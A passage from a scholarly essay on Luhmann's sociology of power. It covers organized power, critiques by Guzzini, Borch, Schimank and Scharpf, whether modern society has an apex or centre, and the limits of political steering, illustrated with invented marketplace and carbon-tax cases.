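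Much of what people ordinarily call power has little to do with the state. A foreman tells workers what to do, a company gets a tax cut by promising to build a plant, and a newspaper editor decides which scandals the town hears about.

Luhmann devoted a chapter of *Power* to organized power, and his work on organizations explains why a foreman does not need to make a fresh threat with every instruction. An employee agrees in advance, in exchange for a wage, to follow instructions within certain limits. If he refuses one, he calls into question his membership in the organization as well as that particular task, so the possibility of exclusion backs the orders he receives.

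The German sociologist Stefan Kühl objects to treating this arrangement as power that runs from top to bottom. In his working paper *Zum Zusammenspiel von „Überwachung von Mitarbeitern“ und „Unterwachung von Vorgesetzten“* (2010), he argues that hierarchy provides a framework in which superiors watch over their staff and staff watch over their superiors. This agrees with Luhmann's expectation that long chains of command produce counter-power. Luhmann's theory can therefore account for command inside firms, and the usual complaint that he ignored the subject is mistaken. But the later theory gives no reason to regard a firm's hierarchy as politically important.

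The company that wants a tax cut is harder to classify. If it offers to build a plant in return for lower taxes, it uses money. If it already employs half the town and threatens to leave, it links a demand to a sanction, which is power as Luhmann defined it in 1975. In the later theory, the threatened closure is an economic event that irritates politics, and the council responds because it fears losing votes. This description may be accurate, but it leaves out that the company made a demand and got what it asked for.

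### Who is answerable

Guzzini's main objection concerns what people do when they call something power. He calls this an external critique because it does not depend on finding a contradiction in Luhmann's theory. It starts from the political theorist William Connolly's observation that attributing power to someone resembles an accusation, which the accused must deny or justify. A tenant can demand reasons for a rent increase if the landlord had the power to make it smaller, but has nobody to ask if the market set the rent.

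On this view, the word "power" marks out what human decisions could change, and so what can become a political issue. Guzzini uses the theorist Peter Morriss's distinction between three contexts in which people need the concept. They may want to know what they or others can bring about, to blame or excuse somebody, or to judge a whole society. Guzzini concludes that attributing power calls for a justification in all three, even where no individual is to blame.

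Guzzini then argues that a theory of society is part of the society it describes, so its descriptions can affect how people act. Luhmann's later theory confines power to the political system and presents the separation of systems as the result of evolution. Guzzini says anyone who accepts this description will treat attempts to move the boundaries of politics as mistakes, and he compares the effect with Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative. Thornhill similarly reports that Luhmann regarded protest from outside a system as at most a source of information about friction between the system and its environment.

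Luhmann's theory offers three replies to this objection. First, power in his sense requires that alter could have decided differently, so his concept preserves a choice for which someone can answer. Second, he thought the way people ascribe responsibility was a social process worth studying. In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* he argued that anyone interested in causes has to observe how observers assign them, and that politicians act under the illusion that they control far more causes than they do. Third, a sociologist who repeats the ascriptions of one party to a dispute can no longer study how the dispute arises.

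The other reply is that politics can take up any subject. A government can put rents on its agenda whether or not sociologists call them an instance of power. The tenant can also demand reasons for an increase and hold the landlord responsible without calling it power, for example by asking whether it is legal.

These replies meet the charge that Luhmann made political questions impossible to ask, but they do not fully remove the suspicion that his theory favours existing arrangements. In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* he no longer described the division into function systems as progress. He accepted that society could be organised in another way, but argued that it had come to depend on the performance of these systems, so any restructuring that changed the form of differentiation would have catastrophic consequences. He needed to support this claim with evidence, and a general argument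 about dependence does not supply it for a particular reform. A country can move hospitals from private to public ownership, for instance, without abolishing the difference between medicine and politics.

### Foucault and Bourdieu as alternatives

Guzzini strengthens the external critique by arguing that a theory can start from society instead of individuals without reducing power in this way. His examples are the French theories of Foucault and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He chose them because neither explains society by the choices of independent individuals, so both share important assumptions with Luhmann.

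Foucault and Luhmann both gave up the idea of a person who exists fully formed before society acts on him. Luhmann divided the person among separate systems. Foucault kept the person in view as the place where relations of power meet, and studied how those relations form him through training and the categories that others apply to him. On this account, a soldier acquires his posture and his idea of himself in the same drills that make him obedient. Guzzini adds that Foucault questioned the history of the concepts people use, whereas Luhmann tended to take functional differentiation as given.

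Luhmann rejected this view. The sociologist Matthias Leanza quotes his complaint that French authors tended to give the formation of systems a political colouring. Against Foucault and others, Luhmann held that society takes its form through differentiation and needed no original act of violence against itself. In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* he remarked that intellectuals were free to prefer their own concept of politics, but that they would lose access to the operations that now make up the political system. For example, someone who calls the arrangement of school desks political will struggle to say what changes when the same question reaches parliament. This is a good reason for a narrow concept of politics but a weaker one for a narrow concept of power, because we can say that a teacher exercises power over pupils without calling the classroom part of politics.

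Bourdieu is closer to Luhmann. He divided society into fields such as art, science and the economy, each with its own rules and stakes. People who grow up or train in a field acquire dispositions, which he called a habitus, that make its rules seem natural. A field can therefore perpetuate itself much as one of Luhmann's systems does, but Bourdieu thought its boundaries had to be established by empirical research.

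Bourdieu differs most from Luhmann in his concept of capital. People enter a field with different amounts of money, useful acquaintances and education, and each kind of capital counts for more in some fields than in others. A rich collector cannot buy recognition as a painter, but her money influences which painters can make a living. Guzzini thinks that this lets Bourdieu explain how some groups can do well in many fields at once even though no field rules the others. A society without a single centre can then still have a hierarchy of people. Guzzini makes a similar point with the economist Susan Strange, who described how multinational companies and mafias had taken over tasks that states once performed.

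Luhmann's objection to the classical theory of power also applies to Bourdieu's concept of capital. Capital, like power in the classical theory, looks like something a person owns, which leaves open why others honour it on a given occasion. Bourdieu largely meets this objection by arguing that capital's value depends on the field. Luhmann could also point out that a wealthy family succeeds in the economy by paying and in court by having good legal arguments. Its money need not turn into law for the family to win both times, because the money only pays for a better lawyer.

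That describes each step fairly, but explaining why the same families keep winning requires following the families, as a researcher using Bourdieu's concepts would. Luhmann thought that inclusion in the function systems, or exclusion from them, had become more important than the old ranking of classes. Guzzini replies that systematic exclusion produces a ranking of its own. Bourdieu's approach is better on this question, but that is no reason to abandon Luhmann's account of how courts or markets reach their results.

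### Power without threats

In *Systemic Power* (2005), the Danish sociologist Christian Borch objected to Luhmann's decision to tie power to negative sanctions, a part of the theory that had hardly changed between 1975 and 2000. The objection is serious because Luhmann had attacked the classical theorists for picturing power as the breaking of a resisting will, and a ruler who threatens to punish disobedience fits that picture. Foucault, by contrast, drew attention to ways of guiding conduct that need no threat, such as timetables, examinations and expert advice. If a clinic persuades patients to record what they eat, and the patients begin to judge themselves by the record, their behaviour has changed in a direction that others chose, without any threat.

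The best reply is that Luhmann covered such cases under a different name. Both *Macht im System* and *Power* contain a chapter on the generalization of influence, his term for how one party's suggestions come to be convincing beyond a single occasion. *Power* distinguishes authority, reputation and leadership as forms of it. A patient may follow a doctor because earlier advice proved right, or because the doctor can report the patient to an employer. In the first case, bad advice damages the doctor's authority, while in the second, the threat loses its effect when the patient finds another job. Using one word for both would make these differences easier to miss.

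The French sociologist Michel Crozier found that people in organizations gain power when others depend on them to remove an uncertainty, as when only the maintenance workers know how to repair a machine. In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* Luhmann accepted this finding but thought it left unexplained where the uncertainty comes from. The example fits his definition of power because the maintenance workers can delay a repair, a sanction that everyone in the factory would like to avoid.

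The clinic does not fit Luhmann's account of power, and calling its methods "influence" does not explain how they work. If influence without threats is as common as Borch's objection implies, a theory of modern society needs an account of influence as detailed as its account of power. Luhmann did not provide one, though his distinction between power and influence is still worth keeping.

Luhmann regarded violence as the ultimate sanction, and Guzzini raises a related difficulty with this view. He argues that Soviet governments during the Cold War preferred to define their relations with the West in military terms because they would have looked weaker in economic ones. The military threat made the relationship predictable for them, while Western offers of trade and free movement seemed more dangerous. He adds that nuclear warheads are a poor means of influencing interest rates. This objection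 weakens Luhmann's broad concept of 1975, in which one kind of sanction had to back power in every area of life, more than it weakens his later one. Inside a state, the police can in the end overpower almost anybody, so violence can back any lawful order. Tying power to politics therefore made Luhmann's claim about violence more plausible, although relations between states remain an exception.

### A marketplace closes a seller's account

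An invented case can test what the narrow concept covers. Anna sells lamps through an online marketplace, where she makes nine-tenths of her sales. The marketplace tells her it will close her account in seven days unless she stops selling the same lamps for less on her own website. She raises her prices there.

This is power by the 1975 definition, because the marketplace gives Anna an order she could have refused and links it to an outcome she very much wants to avoid. A hobbyist who sells two lamps a year and doesn't rely on the income would probably see the message as the end of an offer, and he might not reply. The same message can therefore work through power for one seller and through money for another.

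Luhmann's definition also requires that the marketplace would rather not close Anna's account. Suppose it sells lamps itself and would be glad to lose a competitor. Closing the account is then not an avoidance alternative for the marketplace, and its message is a pretext for a decision it has already made. Anna can find out whether this is so by complying. If the marketplace closes her account anyway, it has harmed her without exercising power over her.

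In the later theory, the marketplace is an organization in the economy, and closing an account cuts off future payments. Power may occur between the marketplace and its sellers, but it should not be able to reproduce itself there as it does in politics. A large marketplace is a hard test for that claim because it has rules, penalties and a complaints department, and every account it closes makes its next threat more credible to thousands of people. A defender of Luhmann can answer that the sellers stay because the customers are there, and that the threat would lose its force within weeks if the customers left. This answer is strongest where sellers can go elsewhere. If nearly all customers use a single marketplace and have no reason to leave, its power depends on the economy only as a government's power depends on taxes.

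The marketplace's rules also look like law, because they take the "if this, then that" form of legal programmes and Anna can appeal. But Thornhill explains that law, in Luhmann's theory, also sets up a counter-power against those who give orders. The marketplace's own complaints department cannot do this reliably, because the party that gave the order also judges the complaint. When Anna sues, the legal system deals with the closure, and a court asks whether the contract allowed the marketplace to set such a condition and whether the clause is valid. If she wins and the marketplace still refuses to reopen her account, she can call on the state's power, which is political even in the narrow sense.

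Now suppose the marketplace sends no message. It moves Anna's lamps from the first page of the search results to the ninth, and her sales collapse. She blames the season. Her customers see other lamps and take the list as a guide to what is on sale. By Luhmann's 1981 statement, this is not power, just as it was not power when a manager quietly dropped the day shifts from the rota. The marketplace has nevertheless decided what thousands of people will see, and Anna may lose her business. Her losses can be stated accurately in money, but the law may not apply if no rule covers search results.

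Guzzini's point about responsibility has most force in cases like this. To demand an explanation, Anna would first have to claim that somebody decided where her lamps appear. If a journalist reports that the marketplace lowers the ranking of sellers who charge less elsewhere, other sellers will raise their prices to protect their positions. The marketplace will then have power over them by any of Luhmann's definitions. Once the practice is reported, Anna can complain about it and politicians can investigate it.

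## A society without an apex or a centre

Luhmann could treat power as the medium of one system among many because he thought politics no longer stands above the rest of society. He argued this against the political theory of his day in *Political Theory in the Welfare State* (1981) and gave the historical background in *Theory of Society* (1997). In the article *Globalization or World Society?* (1997), he wrote of "a society without top and without centre", which evolves but cannot control itself.

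An apex is a part of society whose higher rank all the other parts accept. A centre is a part from which the others take their lead. Either one could represent society by describing it in a way that holds for everybody, or direct it by deciding what the other parts do in their own fields. Luhmann denied that any part of modern society can do either. A president can speak in the nation's name, but bankers, bishops and physicists need not share her account of society, and her opponents will treat the speech as a move in the next campaign. Her government also cannot settle by decree what counts as true.

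### Four ways to divide a society

Luhmann classified societies by how they divide into parts. Baraldi and colleagues explain that he looked at where the parts draw their boundaries and whether they are alike. He found four main forms of division in history. A society can combine several, but one is primary and limits how the others operate.

The earliest societies consisted of similar segments, such as families, clans or villages. They had no ruler over the whole, so the lack of an apex is not in itself new. But the segments saw the world in much the same way, so an elder's description of life in his own village fitted the others fairly well. In that sense any part could represent the whole. People kept up relations between the segments by returning gifts and help. Once some families became too rich for their neighbours to reciprocate, this norm of reciprocity broke down and unequal parts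 emerged.

In ancient cities and large empires, a centre that thought of itself as civilised ruled over a periphery where people still lived in segments. The capital had the officials and the written records, so whoever ruled there could speak for the empire, though his orders did not necessarily reach far. Baraldi and colleagues call the centre a kind of island because it had so little contact with the periphery.

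Europe between the late Middle Ages and the seventeenth century is Luhmann's main example of ranked strata. The aristocracy closed itself off by forbidding marriage outside its own ranks. Few people outside the upper stratum could write, so its description of society was the one that lasted. A nobleman's rank counted in court, in church and in business.

In *The Rise of Complexity*, Ahlers describes the ruler at the top of a premodern society as representing its richest, most knowledgeable and most cultivated element. Yet premodern rulers dealt with few matters, including taxes, roads, weapons and some monopolies such as salt. A medieval king controlled much less of daily life than a modern ministry of health does. He was the apex of society because people in every walk of life accepted his rank.

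Function systems replaced strata as society's primary divisions during the eighteenth century. They are as different from one another as nobles and peasants were, but they are not ranked, because each treats its own function as the most important and none can impose that priority on the others. A company bases its decisions on profit rather than scientific truth, even though its managers know that society needs science. Each system therefore has its own description of society. Luhmann called such a society "polycontextural", a word he took from the logician Gotthard Günther.

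The older forms still exist inside the new one, but they no longer determine how the most important parts of society relate to one another. States, companies and schools are segments, since each resembles others of its kind, and there are still social classes.

### What the claim leaves room for

Luhmann did not deny that there are elites, and he wrote that individuals, families and groups use their networks to their own advantage, as everyone else does. But he doubted that anyone could change society by winning elites over or removing them. In a ranked society, he argued, reformers and revolutionaries could know who the influential people were and where to find them, and could expect results from persuading or overthrowing them. Today the head of a large bank may get a minister to return her calls, but if she resigns, banks will go on lending by the same criteria.

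For Luhmann, society's systems are equal in rank because none can replace another's criterion with its own, however much money or influence it has. A finance ministry may have far more money than the country's poets, but its spending does not make a bad poem good. He did not think that all systems are equally strong. The *Translators' Introduction* to *The Differentiation of Society* (1982), a collection of his essays, stresses that he never suggested government had become less extensive or less powerful than in the past, and adds that such a claim would be absurd.

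Many systems also have centres of their own. In *Law as a Social System*, Luhmann placed the courts at the centre of the legal system because they have to decide. A parliament can leave a question open for years and two firms can do business without a contract, but a judge must rule even when the law is unclear. The state is the centre of the political system. Parties and interest groups direct their demands at it because it takes responsibility for binding decisions in its territory. Luhmann placed the banks at the centre of the economy. They borrow from people who want to pay later and lend to people who want to pay now, which allows payments that could not otherwise happen.

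Each of these is the centre of its own system only. A supreme court can declare a government's budget illegal, but it cannot then govern. Even within politics, a centre explains less than one might expect. *Democratic and Authoritarian Political Systems in 21st Century World Society* (Ahlers, Krichewsky and colleagues, 2021) recommends studying China's villages, cities and provinces, and the way decisions are spread among them, to understand the Chinese state. Rudolf Stichweh, a co-author of the book, is among the best-known sociologists to have continued Luhmann's work.

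### Why irreplaceable systems cannot rule one another

Luhmann's argument starts from the claim that each function system is the only one that serves its function, so only politics produces decisions that bind everybody. Ahlers and Stichweh (2022), in *Die Bipolarität von Demokratie und Autoritarismus und ihre gesellschaftlichen Ursprünge* ("The Bipolarity of Democracy and Authoritarianism and Its Societal Origins"), conclude that people who want a binding solution to a social problem have to bring it into politics. A critic could object that companies, clubs and churches make binding rules too. Luhmann would answer that a function belongs to a kind of communication and not to an organisation, so a company's contracts are part of the legal system even if no lawyer works there. This answer defends the claim partly by definition, because it counts any communication that serves law's function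 as law.

The next premise is that no system can stand in for another. In a farming village, each household grew food, taught its children, nursed its sick and prayed, and if one failed, another could take over its work. Luhmann argued in *Ecological Communication* that modern society has given up this redundancy. If researchers fail to find a vaccine, the government can give them more money, but a parliamentary vote cannot make a useless vaccine work. Since society depends on every function, none has general priority over the others.

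Being irreplaceable protects a function system from abolition, but another system could still command it. An orchestra cannot do without its oboist, yet the conductor directs him even though she cannot play the oboe. Luhmann's conclusion that no system can command the others therefore also depends on operational closure. The oboist can follow the conductor because they read the same score and agree that she sets the tempo, whereas function systems share nothing comparable. The factory on the river, for instance, treated the agency's fine as a cost to weigh against the price of a filter.

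The conclusion is therefore only as strong as the claim about closure. Leydesdorff treats closure as a feature of the model, not of historical events. He can agree that no system now directs the rest, but only as a finding that new evidence could overturn.

Luhmann also argued that nobody can plan from a central and therefore "objective" point of view, because observers in different systems connect causes and effects differently. If youth unemployment rises, an employers' association may blame wages, a school inspector the curriculum, and the opposition the government. A planning office could collect all these explanations, but it would need some criterion for choosing among them, and the others could dispute its choice. Its conclusion would be one more explanation, though it might still be the best available.

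Without a common plan, nothing ensures that developments in one system suit the others. Luhmann's examples include the atomic bomb, which physics made possible and politics has to deal with, and modern medicine, which changes the size and age of the population. He expected the European Court in Luxembourg, rather than the governments in London, Paris or Berlin, to decide how centralised the European Union would become. Yet society can maintain what it has achieved only if all the systems work adequately. The systems therefore become both more independent and more dependent on one another, and a system that subdued another would damage something it needs.

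### Whether the economy dominates the others

The German sociologist Uwe Schimank accepts that modern society consists of function systems but thinks it is also a capitalist society. He argued in 2009 that every system outside the economy depends on money, because its work takes place in organisations that have to pay wages and rent. During the economy's frequent crises, money becomes scarce, and hospitals, universities and theatres come under pressure to operate like businesses.

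A made-up example shows how far this pressure can go. A hospital receives 7,000 euros for each hip replacement, which costs it 6,000, and 3,000 euros for each chronic wound, which costs it 3,500. With 400 patients of each kind a year, it earns 400,000 euros on hips and loses 200,000 on wounds, so closing the wound clinic would double its surplus to 400,000 euros. The doctors would still judge by medical criteria who is ill and which treatment works, so the code of medicine would be intact, but the hospital would be selecting their patients on financial grounds.

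The British political theorist Bob Jessop calls this kind of influence "ecological dominance", a term from biology for a species that shapes the living conditions of others more than they shape its own. A social system is dominant in this sense if other systems have to adapt to it more than it has to adapt to them. Jessop thinks the capitalist economy tends to become dominant because it is unusually flexible, because investors can move across borders to escape constraints, and because it can shift the costs of its crises onto others. In his account, this dominance is a matter of degree, can change over time, and does not require anyone to give orders.

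In the *Author's Preface* to *The Differentiation of Society*, Luhmann wrote that we can no longer define society by giving primacy to one of its functions, and he gave "capitalist" and "socialist" as examples of such definitions. In the 1997 article he accused Marxist critics of returning to the picture of a ranked society with a centre of power. This is a fair objection to theories that put a ruling class at the top, but it doesn't apply to Schimank and Jessop, whose theories don't need a centre.

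Luhmann gave a better reply in *Theory of Society*. He suggested that the system most prone to failure dominates, because no other system can make up for the failure and all of them have to adjust. This follows from his premise that the systems cannot replace one another. He thus concedes that one system can dominate, but denies that it does so by command. After the banking crisis of 2008, governments rescued banks and later cut spending on schools and courts, although no banker had ordered the cuts. The crisis also counts against an earlier and more reassuring idea of Luhmann's, reported in the *Translators' Introduction*, that the separation of systems can keep a crisis in one from spreading to the others.

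If Luhmann was right about failure, dominance should move from one system to another. In 2020, for example, governments closed shops and factories for medical reasons, and the economy had to adapt. Schimank can reply that the need for money continues between crises, since hospitals have to pay their nurses in good years too. These claims are compatible, and researchers could compare how often each system has had to adapt to the others over several decades.

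This objection does not refute the claim that society has no apex, because neither Schimank nor Jessop points to anybody who directs the whole. Luhmann's refusal to call society capitalist is harder to defend. He shows that the economy is not the head of society, but it could still be the system to which the others most often have to adapt. The same question would arise about AI companies if hospitals, courts and ministries all came to depend on them.

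### Class and exclusion

Children of wealthy parents still tend to do better in school and at work than others, and many sociologists take this as a sign that society is still ranked. Luhmann agreed that classes exist but regarded them as "a useless byproduct" of the way function systems select people. For example, a school that grades only by performance favours pupils whose parents read to them, and employers then favour applicants with good grades. Neither the school nor the employer needs classes to function, whereas an aristocratic society could not have existed without unequal rank. Baraldi and colleagues add that function systems constantly reproduce classes and can even strengthen them.

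Luhmann also thought that "exploitation" was the wrong word for what happens to the very poor. He wrote that there is nothing to exploit in the favelas, Brazil's informal settlements, and that their inhabitants suffer from neglect. His argument is not convincing, because many favela residents clean houses or work on building sites for low wages, and their employers benefit.

Luhmann's account of exclusion is stronger. Somebody without a birth certificate may not be able to enrol in school. Without schooling they are unlikely to find regular work, and without papers or a fixed income they may be unable to go to court or call the police. Included people can fail in one system and succeed in another, but for excluded people one exclusion leads to the next. Luhmann wrote that society is tightly integrated only among the excluded.

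This creates a difficulty for the theory, because if a missing document can shut a person out of school, work and the courts, the most important thing about his position in society is settled before any system applies its own code to him. The worst future Luhmann could imagine was one in which inclusion/exclusion became a "metacode" that divided human beings into two groups: persons with careers, and bodies trying to survive the next day. Guzzini's reply that systematic exclusion produces a ranking of its own is strongest in such cases.

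Neither class nor exclusion gives anyone a position from which to direct society. Rich families can profit from banks, courts and schools without being able to coordinate them. The objection therefore casts doubt on the claim that functional differentiation shapes people's lives more than any other division does, but it does not refute the claim that society has no apex.

### One-party states as a test

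One-party states are a harder test, because their rulers claim the position at the apex that Luhmann thought had disappeared. Ahlers and colleagues describe the supremacy of the Communist Party as the Chinese regime's highest value. They argue that because functional differentiation is a structure of world society, no political system can escape it, though autocracies resist and partly negate it. Many autocracies put politics first, while others put another function first, as theocracies do with religion.

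Ahlers and colleagues start their explanation with how rulers see the leading people in other fields. An elite that considers itself irreplaceable tends to see prominent judges, scientists and entrepreneurs as rivals and tries to control them. In a democracy, citizens who govern themselves have reason to let scientists and believers do the same. Ahlers and colleagues find this self-restraint in the American Bill of Rights, which forbids Congress to establish a religion or restrict the press. They sometimes blur the claim that democracies do restrain themselves with the claim that they should, and a democratic majority can vote for more state control.

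China's treatment of science shows how an autocracy deals with a system it needs. During the Cultural Revolution the government closed universities for several years. Today it wants Chinese research to be a central part of world science, but it also censors foreign publications and selects articles for some jointly published journals by their political acceptability. It wants the humanities and social sciences to develop "theory with Chinese characteristics". Ahlers and colleagues doubted in 2021 that China would become the centre of world science as long as it remained an autocracy.

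China has since overtaken the United States in the natural sciences in the Nature Index, which counts articles in leading scientific journals. This weakens the expectation that political control must hold research back, at least in subjects where the party has no stake in the result, though high output does not make a country the centre of world science. Luhmann's theory can accommodate productive research under political control, because the party decides who gets a laboratory and chemists in other countries use the usual methods to check whether the results are true.

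Authoritarian courts are more of a problem for Luhmann's theory. Ahlers and colleagues note that in most autocracies the judiciary belongs to the executive and mainly controls citizens, not the people in power. Suppose a party committee settles the verdict against a dissident before the trial begins. The judge still cites statutes, but the distinction between legal and illegal has not decided the case. In the next courtroom, another judge may settle a dispute over a delivery of bricks entirely by the law. Law in such a country seems partly autonomous, which Luhmann ruled out as a possibility. This evidence favours Leydesdorff's version of the theory, in which systems can be more or less separate.

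Ahlers finds that democracies and autocracies now have much the same ministries, parliaments, parties and elections, which suggests that rulers everywhere have had to adapt to a complex society. But she warns that some of these institutions may be copies in form only, so researchers have to find out who can actually make decisions.

Luhmann allowed that a society could return to ranked strata but thought this probable only after a large-scale catastrophe. His followers can cite the Soviet Union's collapse as evidence that central direction fails, but the Soviet state lasted almost seventy years, and the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949. Unless Luhmann's followers specify how long a centrally directed society would have to last, or how well it would have to perform, no regime could count against the theory.

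The democratic state poses a further difficulty. Luhmann saw constitutions and basic rights as decisive steps towards a society of separate systems, but Wansleben (2020) argues that his scepticism about the state kept him from analysing other ways it supports the boundaries between systems, such as through the welfare state. If the other systems owe part of their autonomy to political restraint, a government that abandons this restraint can damage all of them, which art and science cannot do.

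Being able to damage a system is still different from being able to run it. In 1948 the Soviet leadership backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the accepted theory of heredity, and geneticists lost their posts and laboratories. The leadership's backing did not make Lysenko's theory true, and when it dropped him in the mid-1960s, Soviet biologists had to catch up with nearly two decades of foreign research.

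## Whether politics can steer other systems

A government cannot decide which theory of heredity is true, but it can pay geneticists, regulate their laboratories and change what schools teach. Much of modern government consists of such attempts to bring about a chosen result outside politics, which German political scientists call steering (*Steuerung*). Luhmann kept the word but defined it so that no system can steer another. His critics replied that governments regularly steer other systems, though often badly.

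### Steering as a system's work on itself

In *Limits of Steering* (published in English in 1997), Luhmann described steering as a particular way of using distinctions. The core of his definition is "the attempt to reduce the difference" (quoted in Mölders's *Irritation Design*, 2021) between the state a system observes and the state it prefers.

Suppose a labour ministry sees unemployment at 8 per cent and wants 5. Government statisticians produce the first number and a coalition agreement contains the second, so both belong to politics. The ministry steers when it tries to narrow the gap. It can pay for training courses and hope that employers hire the graduates, or it can stop counting people on courses as unemployed. Either method can narrow the gap, but only the first changes anything in the economy, where employers hire according to their sales and wage costs.

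Luhmann concluded that the political system can steer only itself. The same holds for a company trying to close the gap between planned and actual profit. He wrote that the way politics steers itself has enormous effects on the rest of society, but that those effects are no longer steering and nobody can steer them.

One reason is that other people notice the attempt. If a government announces in September that it will subsidise heat pumps from January, buyers wait and installers raise their prices before the scheme starts. Luhmann wrote that whoever puts a purpose into the world must then play with this purpose against the world. He thought this could not go well, or at least not as the planner imagines.

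Governments work mainly through law and money. They can forbid something or make it more expensive, and Luhmann thought that this usually changes the "relative attraction" of the programmes another system chooses among. A company adopts a cleaner process because it is now profitable, so the decision is still an economic one. Mölders points out that both sides can gain, since the politicians can show voters cleaner air and the company can advertise itself as green. Luhmann added that environmental rules may also bankrupt companies. He expected politics to respond to ecological problems with rhetoric, the economy with higher prices, and science with research projects that uncover still more ignorance.

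### A carbon tax on its way through three systems

An invented example shows where a political intention can get lost. A government wants industry to emit a fifth less carbon dioxide and proposes a tax of 50 euros a tonne. One cement plant emits a million tonnes a year and earns 35 million euros before the tax. It could cut its emissions by a fifth with a cleaner fuel that costs an extra 8 million euros a year. Each tonne avoided would cost 40 euros, so a tax of 50 euros seems high enough.

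The proposal first has to win political support. The opposition campaigns against higher prices, a coalition partner worries about jobs in its strongholds, and the government settles for 30 euros. The minister can still claim success because the country now has a carbon tax. But the opposition promises to abolish it, so a company that expects the opposition to win has little reason to buy equipment that takes ten years to pay for itself.

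Officials then have to write the compromise as a legal rule. A politician can say that the tax should hit polluters and spare jobs, but a judge needs to know which installations it covers and how to measure a tonne of emissions. Suppose the statute exempts plants "exposed to foreign competition" because the government wants to protect a steelworks. A brickworks and a glass factory sue because they compete with imports too, and the court, which has to treat like cases alike, exempts them as well. The judges have applied the law correctly, but the tax now covers much less of industry than the government planned.

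In the economy, the plant's managers compare profits. The table shows a case in which they cannot raise prices, because their customers could import cement from a country without the tax. Profits are in millions of euros a year.

| Tax | Profit with the old fuel | Profit after switching | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 euros on every tonne | 5 | 3 | It pays and emits as much as before |
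| 50 euros on every tonne | −15 | −13 | It closes |
| 50 euros on every tonne above 600,000 | 15 | 17 | It switches and emits a fifth less |

No uniform tax rate makes this plant switch, because switching becomes cheaper than paying the tax only above 40 euros, and above 35 euros the plant loses money whatever it burns. If it closes, builders import their cement, and kilns abroad emit roughly what the plant used to emit. The national statistics show a fall of a million tonnes, where the government had hoped for 200,000. Politics has more than closed the gap it defined, but global emissions have barely fallen.

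The last row works because the plant pays nothing on most of its emissions but still saves 50 euros on each tonne it avoids. Officials could find this rule only by learning the plant's costs, which its managers have a reason to exaggerate. If officials do learn the costs, they can get what they wanted.

The managers think about profit in every row, even when the government reaches its target. Taxation relies on this indifference. The *Translators' Introduction* recalls Adam Smith's view that a tax in money is better than forced labour, because the authorities need not care how a peasant earns the money. A carbon tax similarly leaves each manager to look for the cheapest reduction, which officials could hardly do for every plant. But this means officials cannot be sure which reduction a manager will find, or whether she will close the plant.

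### Scharpf's reply

Luhmann and Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne, debated this question at a congress of German political scientists in Darmstadt in September 1988. The journal *Politische Vierteljahresschrift* printed the exchange in 1989. Scharpf's institute had been studying how far governments could steer health care, science and large technical systems, so he had cases to draw on.

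Luhmann considered it pointless to ask whether anybody can steer a society, an economy or anything else as complex. In *Politische Steuerung*, a text in a posthumous collection, Luhmann (2020) wrote that the answer is certainly no, but that this only shows the question is wrong.

Scharpf noticed that Luhmann's position had hardened. In 1981 Luhmann still weighed the case for a broad role for politics against the case for a narrow one, and discussed each difficulty of steering separately. By 1988 he presented steering as impossible. He no longer discussed the large differences in how competition policy and labour-market policy work. Scharpf said that if Luhmann was right, political scientists could stop asking when policies succeed and would be left studying elections, parties and coalitions.

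Yet many policies do succeed. Oil companies protested against unleaded petrol but sold it once environmental rules required them to. Schools introduced the "new mathematics" after political intervention and later dropped it. British governments held down health spending, and in practice older patients went without organ transplants and expensive machines. Scharpf chose such simple examples on purpose, because Luhmann could have dismissed any subtler success as mere influence. Luhmann had never drawn a clear line between steering, which he thought impossible, and the influence he agreed politics has.

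Under Luhmann's definition of steering, even the switch to unleaded petrol does not show that politics can steer the economy. The oil companies changed their product because the old one had become illegal and therefore unprofitable. But if that is the defence, the claim that steering is impossible is true by definition, and it no longer helps a minister judge whether a particular ban will work. She needs to know whether the companies will do roughly what she wants, whatever their reasons, and with petrol they did.

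Scharpf also thought that Luhmann had described society in only one dimension. Legal argument may differ from economic calculation, but an organisation has to master both. Companies have legal departments, and large research organisations appoint a commercial director alongside the scientific one. Some organisations, such as commercial clinics and corporate laboratories, belong to several function systems at once. Industry paid for nearly 60 per cent of West German research at the time. Scharpf admitted that the barriers reappear inside organisations, where lawyers and engineers misunderstand each other, but an organisation that could not settle their disagreements would not last.

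Scharpf drew support for this from Luhmann's own theory, which treats organisations as systems made up of decisions. An organisation bound by its earlier decisions can act as a unit, and he saw no reason why a less formal group could never do the same to some degree. Politicians can also learn how people in other fields think. They don't need to speculate in currencies to guess how speculators will respond to a government announcement.

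Luhmann could still object that even a large ministry is a single actor facing the rest of the world. Scharpf accepted this, but argued that steering, if it happens at all, is done by several actors together, each with some of the means and each taking account of what the others will do. He analysed such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another. For example, two cement companies might both prefer an industry with clean fuel, but each would lose customers by switching alone. Neither switches, although both would prefer that they both did. Both companies could predict this outcome, so it is not one of the surprises on which Luhmann based his pessimism. A government that understands the situation can require both to switch.

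Scharpf explained the declining success of national economic policy by arguing that a government can steer companies only if it controls the market in which they compete. Until the 1970s, a government or an agreement among companies could suspend competitive pressure within a country. Once companies competed across borders, no single state could protect its own from rivals that did not follow its rules. This explains the failure without assuming that systems are closed, and it implies that the remedy is rules covering the whole market.

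According to Scharpf, Luhmann overestimated how much other fields resist political steering and underestimated how weak governments are. Fields where formal organisations dominate respond fairly well to law and money, because organisations depend on both, whereas families and classrooms are much harder to influence from outside. Well-organised fields can also become strong enough to veto a policy, so the government has to negotiate with them. And a government often fails to act as a unit, because its coalition partners, ministries and regions have different interests. Scharpf conceded that failures outnumber successes. He wanted researchers to find out what distinguishes the two, and a theory that rules out success in advance discourages them from looking.

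He went too far when he argued that politics must be able to intervene in other systems because somebody has to set binding rules for competition and the training of doctors, and that is the job of politics. The fact that a task is necessary does not show that anyone can perform it. A state can require a medical degree, but it still depends on medical schools to turn students into good doctors.

Luhmann and Scharpf were closer than their debate suggests. Scharpf (1991) accepted that the state no longer stood above the function systems, and that state socialism had blocked their performance by subjecting them directly to political logic, so he and Luhmann could have agreed about Lysenko. They disagreed about what politics could do in the many cases between giving scientists orders and leaving them alone.

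### Why governments lost some of their grip on the economy

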